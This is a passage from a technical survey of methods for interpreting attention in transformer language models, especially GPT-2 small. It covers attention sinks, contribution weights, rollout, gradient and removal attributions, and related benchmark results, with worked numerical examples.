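| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Swap the first two positions' signals after the first MLP | 0.035 |
| Make the same swap with the raw position vectors | 0.557 |
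| Skip all the MLPs | 0.283 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Cut the keys off from the three extreme coordinates | 0.367 |
| Cut the keys off from three random coordinates | 0.563 |

The second row matters most for reading attention maps. A heat map would colour the word "When" heavily, but the model would attend to that position just as much if the word's own vector were blank. The weight depends on the word's position and hardly at all on which word it is.

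Removing the query bias still leaves 45% of the effect, so the account is incomplete, as Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge. It also can't apply to the first layer, where attention comes before the first MLP. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied that layer of GPT-2 using only the model's parameters. They attribute the first token's high scores there to layer normalisation. Like Ran-Milo and colleagues, they separate the part of a score that compares two positions from the part that depends only on the position receiving attention. The second part can make an attention weight large even if the two words are unrelated.

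### How much a head reads from the first position

Several studies of other models have found that sinks do have short value vectors. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, looked at two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in parallel instead of writing from left to right. The average length was 2.36 for sink tokens and 7.60 for ordinary tokens in one model, and 3.15 and 7.79 in the other. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the sink's value vector typically has between 0.05 and 0.30 times the length of an ordinary one in the same head. (The paper describes this as 3 to 10 times smaller, though 0.05 would be 20 times.)

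The value vector can be short even when the residual stream at the same position is very long. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that in DeepSeek-14B, the stream at the first token is several orders of magnitude longer than at normal tokens, but the first token's key and value vectors are shorter. Layer normalisation rescales the stream before a head reads it, and a value matrix can give little weight to the few coordinates that make the stream so long. The same might be true of GPT-2's three extreme coordinates.

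In GPT-2 small, the first position probably has short value vectors in most of the heads that attend to it, but neither Oh and Schuler nor Ran-Milo and colleagues establish this. Oh and Schuler mention that special tokens, such as GPT-2's end-of-text marker, have value vectors of nearly zero length. But they cite a 2020 analysis for this and describe their own paper as newly applying that kind of analysis to GPT-2, so the original measurements seem to come from other models. Ran-Milo and colleagues did not report the lengths of value vectors, and they make no claim about what the sink is for.

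Because of the causal mask, the first position can attend only to itself, so the first token is the only part of the text that affects its residual stream. A head that attends to this position gets the same value vector whatever text follows. The attention weight may still vary with that text, so the head in effect adds a fixed vector in varying amounts.

Such a vector can still affect the model's behavior, because it is part of the head's average output and later components may depend on that average. But it would be misleading to describe this as the model using the word "When".

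### Multiplying the weight by the value vector

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), by Goro Kobayashi and colleagues, proposed the first correction to raw weights. It measures how much a head takes from position j by the length of the weighted vector that the head adds to its sum:

‖aᵢⱼ ṽⱼ‖ = aᵢⱼ × ‖ṽⱼ‖

Here ṽⱼ is the value vector at j after the output projection, and the double bars mean a vector's length, or *norm*. Kobayashi and colleagues called this method *norm-based analysis*. It counts a large weight for less when the vector is short, which seems to be the right correction for null attention. To get corrected weights for GPT-2 small, Oh and Schuler divided these products by their total so that they add up to 1.

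A length has no direction, however. Two long vectors that point in opposite ways cancel when the head adds them up, yet norm-based analysis would give both a high score. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore ask how much of the output each weighted vector accounts for. With oᵢ for the head's output at position i, the contribution weight of position j is:

cᵢⱼ = (oᵢ · aᵢⱼṽⱼ) / ‖oᵢ‖² = aᵢⱼ × (‖ṽⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, ṽⱼ)

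The right-hand side is the product of the attention weight, the relative length of the value vector and the cosine of the angle between the value vector and the output. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Like attention weights, contribution weights add up to 1 across positions, but they can be negative or greater than 1.

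For example, a head might attend to three positions, each with a value vector of two numbers. The first position resembles a sink because it has a large weight and a short value vector, and that vector points against one of the others.

| Position | Attention weight | Value vector | Weighted vector | Its length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | (−0.2, 0) | (−0.12, 0) | 0.12 | −0.18 |
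| 2 | 0.3 | (2, 0) | (0.60, 0) | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.1 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.30) | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Total | 1.0 | | (0.48, 0.30) | | 1.00 |

The head's output is (0.48, 0.30), with squared length 0.48² + 0.30² = 0.3204. The dot product of the output with position 2's weighted vector is 0.48 × 0.60 = 0.288, about 90% of that squared length.

Position 1 has the largest attention weight, twice that of position 2, but its contribution is the shortest. Its contribution weight also shows that it works slightly against the output, which would have been longer without it.

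Contribution weights measure contributions to what the head writes, which may differ from contributions to the prediction. Suppose that in the example only the second coordinate affects the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Position 3 would then account for all of the head's direct effect and position 2 for none, even though position 3 has a contribution weight of only 0.28. The sign can also mislead, because it depends on whether a position's contribution aligns with the head's output, not on whether it favors the answer. If most of the output of head 10.7 comes from the position of "Mary", that position will have a large positive contribution weight even though the head lowers the score of "Mary".

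Second, contribution weights become extreme when the vectors nearly cancel. If a head gives equal weight to value vectors of (1, 0) and (−0.98, 0), its output is (0.01, 0), and the two contribution weights are 50 and −49. They add up to 1, as they should, but they are hard to interpret as shares of an explanation.

Cunningham and Cirone also define a version for a whole layer, which replaces one head's output with the sum over all heads. A head that writes very little gets small scores at every position, even if it puts 0.9 of its attention on one word. An ordinary attention map can't show this, because every head's weights add up to 1 regardless of how much the head writes.

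They used this version to estimate how well attention weights predict contributions in LLaMA-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Excluding the first token, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution weights. Multiplying them by the relative length of the value vector raised this to 58%, and multiplying them by the cosine instead raised it to 83%. For the first token, attention weights explained only 8%.

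In that model, a larger weight tends to mean a larger contribution, except at the first token. But more than half of the variation comes from the value vectors, which the attention map doesn't show. The direction of these vectors also matters more than their length, which suggests that the 2020 correction left out the more important factor. The figures could be quite different for GPT-2 small.

### Removal tests on larger models

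Cunningham and Cirone tested four measures by intervention, because a measure can account well for a head's output without identifying what the model depends on. The measures were the attention weight, the attention weight times the length of the value vector, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the contribution weight.

The test works as follows:

1. For every head and token, average the token's score over all the positions that attend to it.
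2. In each layer, rank the tokens and set the value vectors of a chosen fraction to zero, letting each change affect the layers that follow.
3. Measure the change in *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, where lower is better.

If a measure is good, removing its highest-ranked tokens should do a lot of damage, and removing its lowest-ranked tokens should do little. Cunningham and Cirone ran this test on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, but not on GPT-2. They used texts of up to 512 tokens from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages).

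Contribution weights came first and raw attention last. Multiplying attention by the length of the value vector helped, dividing by the length of the output helped slightly more, and adding direction brought the largest gain. The order was the same when Cunningham and Cirone removed low-ranked tokens from LLaMA-3.1-8B and measured its accuracy on tests such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Contribution weights led less consistently when they ranked tokens across all layers together, particularly for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B.

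These results are good evidence that raw weights are the worst of the four measures, at least in models of this size. The test favours measures that use the value vectors, though, because it deletes them. Deleting a head's value vector at "Mary" also doesn't remove the word from the model, since other heads may still read the name there and other positions may already hold a copy. The results therefore concern what heads read from positions, not which words of the text mattered.

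Cunningham and Cirone excluded sink tokens from the main test, identifying them by how closely their internal state matches that of the beginning-of-text token. They wanted to measure the importance of meaningful words, and they say deleting sinks would have confounded the comparison. In an appendix, they allowed sinks to be deleted. Removing the tokens with the most attention then made the models collapse at once, while removing those with the highest contribution weights caused a more gradual decline.

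They conclude that attention wrongly identifies sinks as the most critical tokens. But the test defines a good measure as one that finds the tokens whose removal does the most damage, and attention did better here by that definition. A sink can be important to how the model operates even if it is unimportant as a word. Excluding sinks, as Vig and Belinkov did, makes sense for a heat map of meaningful words. But doing so means choosing which kind of importance to measure, and the ranking of the four measures partly depends on that choice.

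### Are attention sinks idle?

If a sink only absorbed unwanted attention, deleting its short value vector should change very little. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar view, in which a head attends to a sink roughly as a way to do nothing. They added an extra token to diffusion language models during training and allowed it to attend only to itself, so it could not pick up information from the text. The models learned to put a good part of their attention on it. In the smaller of two models that started from an existing language model, accuracy rose on seven of eight benchmarks, for example from 44.7% to 55.5% on a set of easy science questions. So a token with no information from the text can still be useful as a place to put attention.

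Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks do more than this. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token's value vectors point slightly against those of the other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the other tokens' value vectors have a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* reports the same slight opposition. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value vectors step by step in the layers that have a sink, perplexity rose steadily, which suggests that these vectors affect the model's predictions.

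They propose that sinks suppress information. A head usually gives small weights to many irrelevant words, and because the value vectors of those words point in broadly similar directions, the small amounts add up. The sink's vector points the other way and cancels some of the total. In a simplified case with one number per value vector, let the sink have −0.2 and every other word 2. A head that puts weight a on the sink then writes:

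output = −0.2a + 2(1 − a)

The output is zero when a is about 0.91 and −0.2 when a is 1. If the sink's value vector were exactly zero, the output would be zero only when the sink had all the attention. Cunningham and Cirone found that head outputs in LLaMA-3.1-8B are smallest when the sink's weight is well below 1.

The shrinking experiment shows that the sink's value vectors affect the model, but it is weaker evidence that their purpose is to suppress noise. The model trained with those vectors and may rely on them as a constant, so shrinking them could do harm for reasons unrelated to the words they oppose. Both accounts hold that a head attends to a sink in order to write less, but they differ over whether the sink's own vector contributes to this effect.

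Either way, the sink contributes much less than its weight suggests. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token gets an average attention weight of 0.708 but an average contribution weight of 0.142. These averages need some caution because the paper prints identical figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, which may be a copying error. The paper also states that accounting for direction as well as length lowers the first token's share further than length alone does, but its figures for the smallest model show the reverse (0.243 with direction, 0.147 without). None of the experiments used GPT-2 small, and its sink may not have the same directional structure, since Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that different models produce sinks by different mechanisms.

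### A position is not a word

Even a perfect measure of what a head takes from a position would not show which words the information came from. An attention map for a late layer labels each column with a word, but the head reads a mixture of information from that word and earlier ones. For example, the S-inhibition heads get information about the position of the first "John" by attending to the second.

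In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed two ways to trace attention back through the layers to the original words. Both treat the model as a network of links between positions in successive layers, and add a link from each position to itself because the residual stream carries a position's contents forward even if no head attends to it.

*Attention rollout* multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the routes. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), a study of image models, gives the usual formula. For each layer l, average the attention maps of all heads to get Āₗ, and mix the result equally with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual stream:

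Âₗ = 0.5 Āₗ + 0.5 I

Then multiply the matrices of all the layers, from last to first:

R = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

The entry in row i and column j of R is the share of position i that rollout traces back to the original token j. Each row adds up to 1.

Consider a model with two layers reading three tokens, A, B and C. In the second layer, C attends to A, B and C with average weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so the map for that layer suggests that B matters eight times as much as A. But suppose that in the first layer B had attended to A with 0.8 and to itself with 0.2, while C had given 0.2 to A, 0.2 to B and 0.6 to itself. After mixing with the identity matrix, the rows are:

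- first layer, row B: 0.4, 0.6, 0
- first layer, row C: 0.1, 0.1, 0.8
- second layer, row C: 0.05, 0.4, 0.55

A can attend only to itself. A's share of C's final state is 0.05 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.265. The same calculation gives 0.295 for B and 0.44 for C. A and B have nearly equal shares because much of the information C got from B had come from A.

*Attention flow* treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the most that could flow from a late position back to each original token. A route can carry no more than its narrowest pipe. In the example, 0.05 can reach A directly, 0.4 through B and 0.1 through C, for a total of 0.55. The flow to B is 0.5, and the flow to C is 0.55. Each number assumes that the whole network serves one token, so the numbers are not shares. Attention flow ranks A above B, the reverse of rollout's order, even though both methods use the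 same attention maps.

Attention flow takes much more computation than rollout, because its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square. The difference matters little for a 14-token sentence, but *AtMan* (2023) calls flow too computationally intense to evaluate on large language models.

### What rollout leaves out

The survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) explains that rollout assumes token identities combine linearly in proportion to the attention weights. Rollout therefore has the same problems as raw weights, and some of them get worse as it multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next.

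- It ignores value vectors. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of almost no length counts as a share of 0.6 before mixing with the residual stream.
- It has no negative numbers, so a token that opposes the output counts in the same way as one that supports it.
- It gives every head an equal vote, including heads that write almost nothing.
- It leaves out the MLPs.
- It doesn't depend on the answer in question. In the test sentence, rollout gives "Mary" and "John" the same scores whether one asks why the logit of "Mary" is high or why that of "John" is low.

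Rollout also assumes an equal split between attention and the residual stream, which is not based on measurements of the particular model. If the residual stream carries much more than the heads add, rollout will overstate how much the words have mixed.

Null attention makes rollout particularly unsuitable for GPT-2 small. Once rollout has traced a share back to the first position, it can't trace it anywhere else, since that position attends only to itself. Ran-Milo and colleagues measured an average first-token weight of 0.563. Mixing with the identity matrix halves this, so each layer moves about 0.28 of the share remaining elsewhere to the first position. After eight such layers, all the other words together keep 0.72^8, or about 7%. This calculation is rough because it treats every position and layer alike, but it implies that rollout would attribute more than 90% of a typical GPT-2 small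 prediction to the first word. In the test sentence, "Mary" and both occurrences of "John" would share the last few percent with everything else after "When".

A user could exclude the first token, as Vig and Belinkov did, and rescale the remaining weights, or multiply the weights by the lengths of the value vectors before rollout. Both methods differ from standard rollout and would need their own tests.

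*AtMan* tried rollout on a model that generates text about images. Rollout was designed for classifiers, so the paper had to adapt it by appending the target answer to the prompt and collecting attention only from those last positions. Large artefacts appeared at the last two patches of the image, possibly because of the causal mask. Rollout also scored far below AtMan's own method, which manipulates attention and measures the change in the output.

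*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* defends rollout on the grounds that it reflects the model's routing of information more directly than gradient-based explanations do. That is true, but it doesn't follow that rollout measures what travelled along each route. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) is more careful, using words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for the exact changes in the model's internal states.

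### How the MLPs change the mixture

An MLP moves nothing between positions, but it can change the proportions of what a position already holds, so leaving out the MLPs when tracing words can mislead. Suppose a position holds (2, 0) from "New" and (0, 1) from "York". If the MLP shrinks the first coordinate to a tenth and triples the second, the position then holds (0.2, 0) from "New" and (0, 3) from "York", although no attention weight has changed.

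*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) extended norm-based analysis to map word contributions before and after the MLP in GPT-2 small and other models. "Feed-forward" is another name for the MLP. Mapping contributions after the MLP is difficult because it contains a non-linear function, so its output isn't the sum of what it would produce for each word separately. For example, a function that turns negative numbers into zero gives 1 for the sum of 3 and −2, but gives 3 and 0 for the two numbers separately, which add up to 3.

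*Integrated gradients* solves this by raising the inputs gradually from zero to their real values and adding up each input's effect along the way. In the example, it assigns 3 to the first number and −2 to the second, which add up to the true output of 1. The contributions always account for the whole output, although a different starting point could divide it differently.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the difference between two maps as 1 minus the rank correlation between their entries, so 0 means that the order of the entries did not change. On 992 Wikipedia passages, the MLPs of GPT-2 small changed the maps by an average of 0.15 per layer, and layer normalisation changed them by 0.38, compared with 0.21 and 0.27 for BERT. The comparison with BERT is a little uncertain because the causal mask sets nearly half of the entries to zero in both of the GPT-2 maps being compared. If the correlation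 included those entries, they could make the two maps look more alike.

The MLPs tended to strengthen links between tokens that belong together, such as the pieces of one word or the words of a fixed expression. One author sorted the 50 most strengthened pairs in each layer by hand, so the categories depend partly on judgment.

Later steps undo much of this. In most layers, the vector that bypasses the MLP is more than twice as long as the one the MLP adds, so the addition mostly preserves the original proportions. The next layer normalisation then shrinks some coordinates in which the MLP's output is unusually large. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of coordinates (about eight of 768) that layer normalisation scales down most, the MLPs' effect on the maps of GPT-2 small fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

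Leaving out the MLPs may therefore be a smaller error than leaving out layer normalisation or the value vectors when tracing words through GPT-2 small. But the MLPs can still matter to the prediction. Kobayashi and colleagues measured only the proportions in which a position mixes other positions, and an MLP can keep those proportions while completely changing what the position represents. The first MLP in GPT-2 small is an extreme case, since without it the model gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

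## Do attention weights agree with gradients and with removing words?

Jain and Wallace found that attention weights in recurrent classifiers agree only weakly with gradients and with the effects of removing words. Other researchers have since compared ways of scoring each word's importance in language models, including several sizes of GPT-2. Averaging attention over all heads sometimes does about as well as gradients at finding the words that a prediction depends on, and sometimes no better than chance. Attention does much better when researchers first work out which heads to include. None of these experiments tested raw attention on GPT-2 small. Gradients and word removal also have faults as measures of importance.

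### Scoring words by removal and by gradient

Let f(x) be the output to explain, such as the logit of "Mary", and let xᵢ be the vector for word i as it enters the model. The leave-one-out score of word i is then:

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

*Gradient times input* takes the dot product of the word's vector and the gradient:

GIᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

If f were linear, the result would equal the effect of setting the word's vector to zero. A related score, the *gradient norm*, is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. It can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the output.

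*Integrated gradients*, which Kobayashi and colleagues used to trace words through the MLPs, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x′ (often all zeros) to the real one:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Integrated gradients can disagree with plain gradients and with removing words, even on a simple function. Suppose either of two words is enough to produce an output of 1, so f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), and both inputs are 1. Removing one word leaves the output at 1, so each leave-one-out score is 0. The gradients are also 0, because the output has levelled off. Integrated gradients gives each word 0.5, because the output rises over the first half of the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and stays flat over the second.

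Removing both words would take the output from 1 to 0, so the zeros are misleading. Two measures can agree because they fail in the same cases. This weakens one of Jain and Wallace's arguments, which relies on gradients and leave-one-out scores agreeing with each other better than either agrees with attention.

### Why "Mary" and not "John"?

The scores also depend on the exact question. In the test sentence, the final "to" makes nearly any name more likely, so it may get a high score for the logit of "Mary" without having anything to do with the choice between the names. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, proposed explaining why a model predicts one word instead of another. For leave-one-out, the score becomes:

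contrastive LOOᵢ = (LOOᵢ for "Mary") − (LOOᵢ for "John")

The gradient versions use the gradient of the difference between the two outputs. The following numbers are invented to show how the answer can change.

| Word removed | LOO for "Mary" | LOO for "John" | Contrastive LOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| final "to" | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| "Mary" | 3.0 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| "gave" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| second "John" | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 |

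For the logit of "Mary" alone, "to" ranks first and the second "John" last. The second "John" moves up to second, behind "Mary", when the ranking is for the choice between the two names, because removing it would make "John" a more acceptable answer.

Researchers often compare two such rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between a word's two ranks and n is the number of words. Here the differences are 2, 1, 1 and 2, which gives ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0. An attention map that matched the first ranking perfectly would have no correlation with the second. The map itself is the same for both questions, because the model computes it before anyone picks two words to compare.

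Yin and Neubig tested their method on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and on GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ by one word, with only one grammatical sentence in each pair. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, the name rules out "himself". They wrote rules to find the deciding word in each sentence and checked how highly each method ranked it. Their main measure was *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked deciding word. An MRR of 1 means a deciding word always ranked first.

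On gender agreement in GPT-2, the contrastive question raised the MRR of gradient times input from 0.468 to 0.791 and the MRR of removal from 0.764 to 0.964. For pairs like "this mouse" and "these mice", it lowered both scores, with gradient times input falling from 0.984 to 0.507 on irregular nouns. In those sentences the deciding word comes immediately before the predicted one, and ordinary gradient times input tends to highlight the last word whatever the question, so its score of 0.984 was probably luck.

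Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The contrastive version therefore helped only slightly more. Yin and Neubig did not evaluate attention weights.

### ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, ran the same kind of test on GPT-2 small. Their method, *ALTI-Logit*, starts from attention weights and adds most of what an attention map leaves out:

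1. In each layer, multiply every head's attention weight for position j by the value vector, the output projection and the unembedding vector of the predicted word. The sum over heads is the number of logits that the layer adds directly by reading from j.
2. Estimate how much of the residual stream at j came from each input word. For this, ALTI-Logit uses ALTI, an earlier method that multiplies shares across layers as rollout does but bases them on contributions instead of raw weights.
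3. Multiply the logits from step 1 by the shares from step 2, then add up the results over positions and layers.

For example, suppose two positions add 10 and 4 logits, and a word accounts for half of the first position and a quarter of the second. The word's score is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. A simpler version, called Logit, skips step 2 and treats each position as if it still held only its own word. To explain a choice between two words, both versions subtract the scores for one from the scores for the other.

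The table shows the MRR for some of the 14 data sets. "Distance" is the average number of tokens between the deciding word and the prediction.

| Data set | Distance | ALTI-Logit | Logit | Removal | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John sentences | 14.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Subject and verb, far apart | 16.4 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
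| Subject and verb, with a distracting noun | 3.9 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| "This" or "these" before a noun | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| "Hated by the teachers" or "by the pie" | 3.3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| "Even" with "also" or "ever" | 3.2 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

ALTI-Logit scored best or tied for best on eight data sets, Logit scored best on four others, and the gradient norm scored best on the last two in the table. Ferrando and colleagues describe their methods as consistently better than the alternatives, which is true for most of the data sets but not those two. On the last one, ALTI-Logit did worse than random.

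These scores measure agreement with what linguists expect the model to use, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility than to faithfulness. The perfect score on the Mary-and-John sentences also depends on a lenient test that counts only the right name as a deciding word. Wang and colleagues intervened on the model and showed that the second "John" matters too, mainly because it changes where the name movers attend. ALTI-Logit treats the attention weights as fixed, so it can't account for a word's effect on them, but this test doesn't lower its score for that omission.

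The results support the limited claim that attention weights are good at finding words that ought to matter when the weights are multiplied by what the heads output and by the effect of that output on the logits. Ferrando and colleagues also used this method to confirm that name movers and negative name movers have opposite roles. But they did not score raw attention on GPT-2, so we don't know how much the method improves on it.

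In machine translation, the attention weights that link each translated word to the source text have been compared with human alignments of 508 German-English sentence pairs. The error rate was 48.6% for raw attention, 41.4% for attention times the length of the value vector, and 26.0% for contributions to the logits. In a larger multilingual model, the error rate was 96.4% for raw attention and 27.3% for logit contributions.

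*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) extends ALTI-Logit to Meta's Llama models. It also reports that ALTI-Logit or its components outperformed attention rollout in earlier tests. The GPT-2 experiments did not include rollout, so that comparison must come from other models.

### Raw attention on larger GPT-2 models

Zhao and Shan (2024) scored raw attention in *ReAGent* on two versions of GPT-2, with 354 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and on four models from other families. They tested the average over all layers and heads, the average over the last layer's heads, and rollout.

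Their yardsticks are versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which for words usually mean:

comprehensiveness = p(y | full text) − p(y | text without the top-ranked words)

sufficiency = p(y | full text) − p(y | top-ranked words only)

Here y is the predicted word. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the words it marks as important makes y much less likely. It also has low sufficiency, as defined here, because y stays nearly as likely when only those words are kept.

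Zhao and Shan changed the formulas in two ways. Instead of deleting whole words, they randomly set some of the numbers in each word's vector to zero. For comprehensiveness, a word with a score of 0.8 loses about 80% of its numbers. For sufficiency, it keeps about 80%. They also compared the whole distribution of next-word probabilities, using the Hellinger distance:

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √(Σ (√pᵥ − √qᵥ)²), over all words v in the vocabulary

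They divided each result by the distance for an all-zero input, and reversed sufficiency so that higher is better for both measures. Results are on a log scale relative to random scores, so 0 means no better than random.

Their own method, ReAGent, repeatedly picks a random 30% of the words and replaces them with words generated by another language model, RoBERTa. If the probability of the predicted word falls, the replaced words gain importance. The table gives comprehensiveness for the two GPT-2 models, with the smaller model first.

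| Method | Word pairs | "Why" questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | −0.23 / 0.05 | 3.14 / 4.29 | 0.51 / 0.30 |
| Attention, last layer | −0.28 / 0.05 | −0.04 / 0.53 | −0.03 / 0.03 |
| Rollout | 0.49 / −0.01 | 0.07 / 0.35 | 0.02 / 0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 1.79 / 2.64 | 3.30 / 4.53 | 0.73 / 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.83 / 2.17 | 3.15 / 4.44 | 2.24 / 3.72 |
| ReAGent | 4.01 / 7.56 | 4.48 / 5.93 | 1.11 / 2.93 |

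Averaged attention nearly matched the gradient methods on the "why" questions, which follow short stories, but the methods' scores hardly differed on that data set. On the smaller model, averaged attention, three gradient methods and LIME all scored between 3.05 and 3.30. On the word pairs, where a prompt that mentions Japan might lead the model to predict "Tokyo", averaged attention did no better than random. Last-layer attention and rollout were close to random almost everywhere.

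Attention did better on sufficiency. Averaged over the three data sets, it scored 0.04 and 0.45 on the two models, while gradient times input scored −0.08 and −0.18.

Another of Zhao and Shan's tests suggests that the poor result on word pairs is partly due to the metric. Each prompt in that data set also contains an irrelevant sentence. For the smaller GPT-2 model, they checked whether each method's top-ranked words included the related word, such as "Japan", and avoided the irrelevant sentence. Averaged attention included the related word in 93.6% of cases and avoided the irrelevant sentence in 70.7%. ReAGent's figures were 93.0% and 71.0%, so the two methods performed almost equally on this test, even though their comprehensiveness scores on the same model and data set differed enormously.

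This is probably because one test uses only the ranking, while the other also uses the size of the scores. If the first token receives most of the attention, as it does in GPT-2 small, "Japan" may rank high with a score of only 0.03. It would then lose about 3% of its numbers, and the prediction would hardly change. Zhao and Shan don't test this explanation. Their comprehensiveness measure also favours ReAGent, which chooses words by a similar experiment.

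Rollout included the related word in only 35.7% of cases but avoided the irrelevant sentence in 93.0%. Both results would make sense if rollout assigned nearly all its weight to the start of the prompt.

### Why gradients can miss attention

When attention and gradients disagree, the gradient may be wrong. The slope of a softmax weight with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), where a is the weight. This is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5, but only 0.0099 when the weight is 0.99. A head that attends almost entirely to one word therefore looks insensitive to that word's key, even though a large change to the key could move its attention elsewhere.

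A head might have two available positions, with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. If patching the first key lowers its score by 6, the gradient predicts that its weight will fall by 6 × 0.0099, or about 0.06. The weight actually falls to 0.20, a drop of 0.79, which is about 13 times the estimate.

This matters for *attribution patching*, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component without running every experiment. *AtP* (2024) identifies two kinds of cases where the method overlooks important components, including saturated attention. The corrected version, AtP-star, recalculates the softmax exactly when it patches a query or key, and uses a gradient only to estimate how the new attention weights affect the output. In the example, the estimate would start from the true drop of 0.79. The paper also describes a check that patches random groups of seemingly unimportant components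 to put a statistical limit on how much the method could have missed.

Saturation isn't the only way for the gradient to disappear. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the full slope of an output z with respect to one attention score sⱼ:

∂z/∂sⱼ = aⱼ Σₖ aₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

where gₖ measures how fast the output changes with the weight on position k. If two positions supply the same information, then gⱼ and gₖ are equal and their term is zero. Raising one weight takes attention from an equally good source.

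Suppose the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the values of g are 1, 1 and 0. The slope for the first position is 0.495 × 0.01 × 1, or about 0.005, even though neither large weight is saturated. Removing the first position alone also barely changes the head's output, because nearly all its weight moves to the second. Removing both positions lowers the output from 0.99 to 0. An attention map would show heavy lines to both positions, so here it is a better guide than the gradient or the single removals.

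Edin and colleagues call this *attention self-repair* and report that it occurs on all the inputs and models they examined. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three ways without changing the model's predictions.

- It flattens the softmax when calculating its slope, by dividing the scores by a *temperature* above 1. With a temperature of 2, the weights in the example become about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07. The slope for the first position is then about six times larger, apart from a constant factor. The aim is to approximate the effect of changing several scores at once.
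- It treats the scale in layer normalisation as fixed. Otherwise, removing one component makes the others look stronger.
- It divides the gradient by 2 wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Suppose the input is 3, the query is 4 times the input, and the key is 5 times the input. Their product is 12 × 15 = 180, but gradient times input gives 360 because it counts the input's effect through the query and again through the key.

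The GIM paper reports that GIM got the best overall results on a public benchmark for finding circuits, which includes GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. It also reports that GIM beat other gradient methods at scoring words, but none of the seven models in that test was GPT-2. The flattening step came from trial and error, so the theory gives a better explanation of why ordinary gradients fail than of why this correction works.

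### What replaces the missing word

Removing a word seems more direct than taking a gradient, but a researcher has to decide what, if anything, to put in its place. Deleting the first "John" from the test sentence leaves "When Mary and went to the store", which is ungrammatical and moves every later word one position earlier. Setting John's vector to zero keeps the positions but gives the model an input that never occurred in training. Replacing "John" with "Peter" gives a normal sentence with three names, in which the later "John" is no longer a repetition. These methods may give "John" different importance.

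Zhao and Shan tested how the choice of replacement words affects their method, ReAGent. For the 354-million-parameter GPT-2, its comprehensiveness was 2.27 with substitutes from RoBERTa, 5.58 with random words, and 2.03 with random words of the same part of speech. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the scores were 5.11, 8.17 and 3.42, respectively. The order was different for sufficiency, which on the smaller model was highest with RoBERTa's substitutes, so neither measure is enough to determine which replacement is right.

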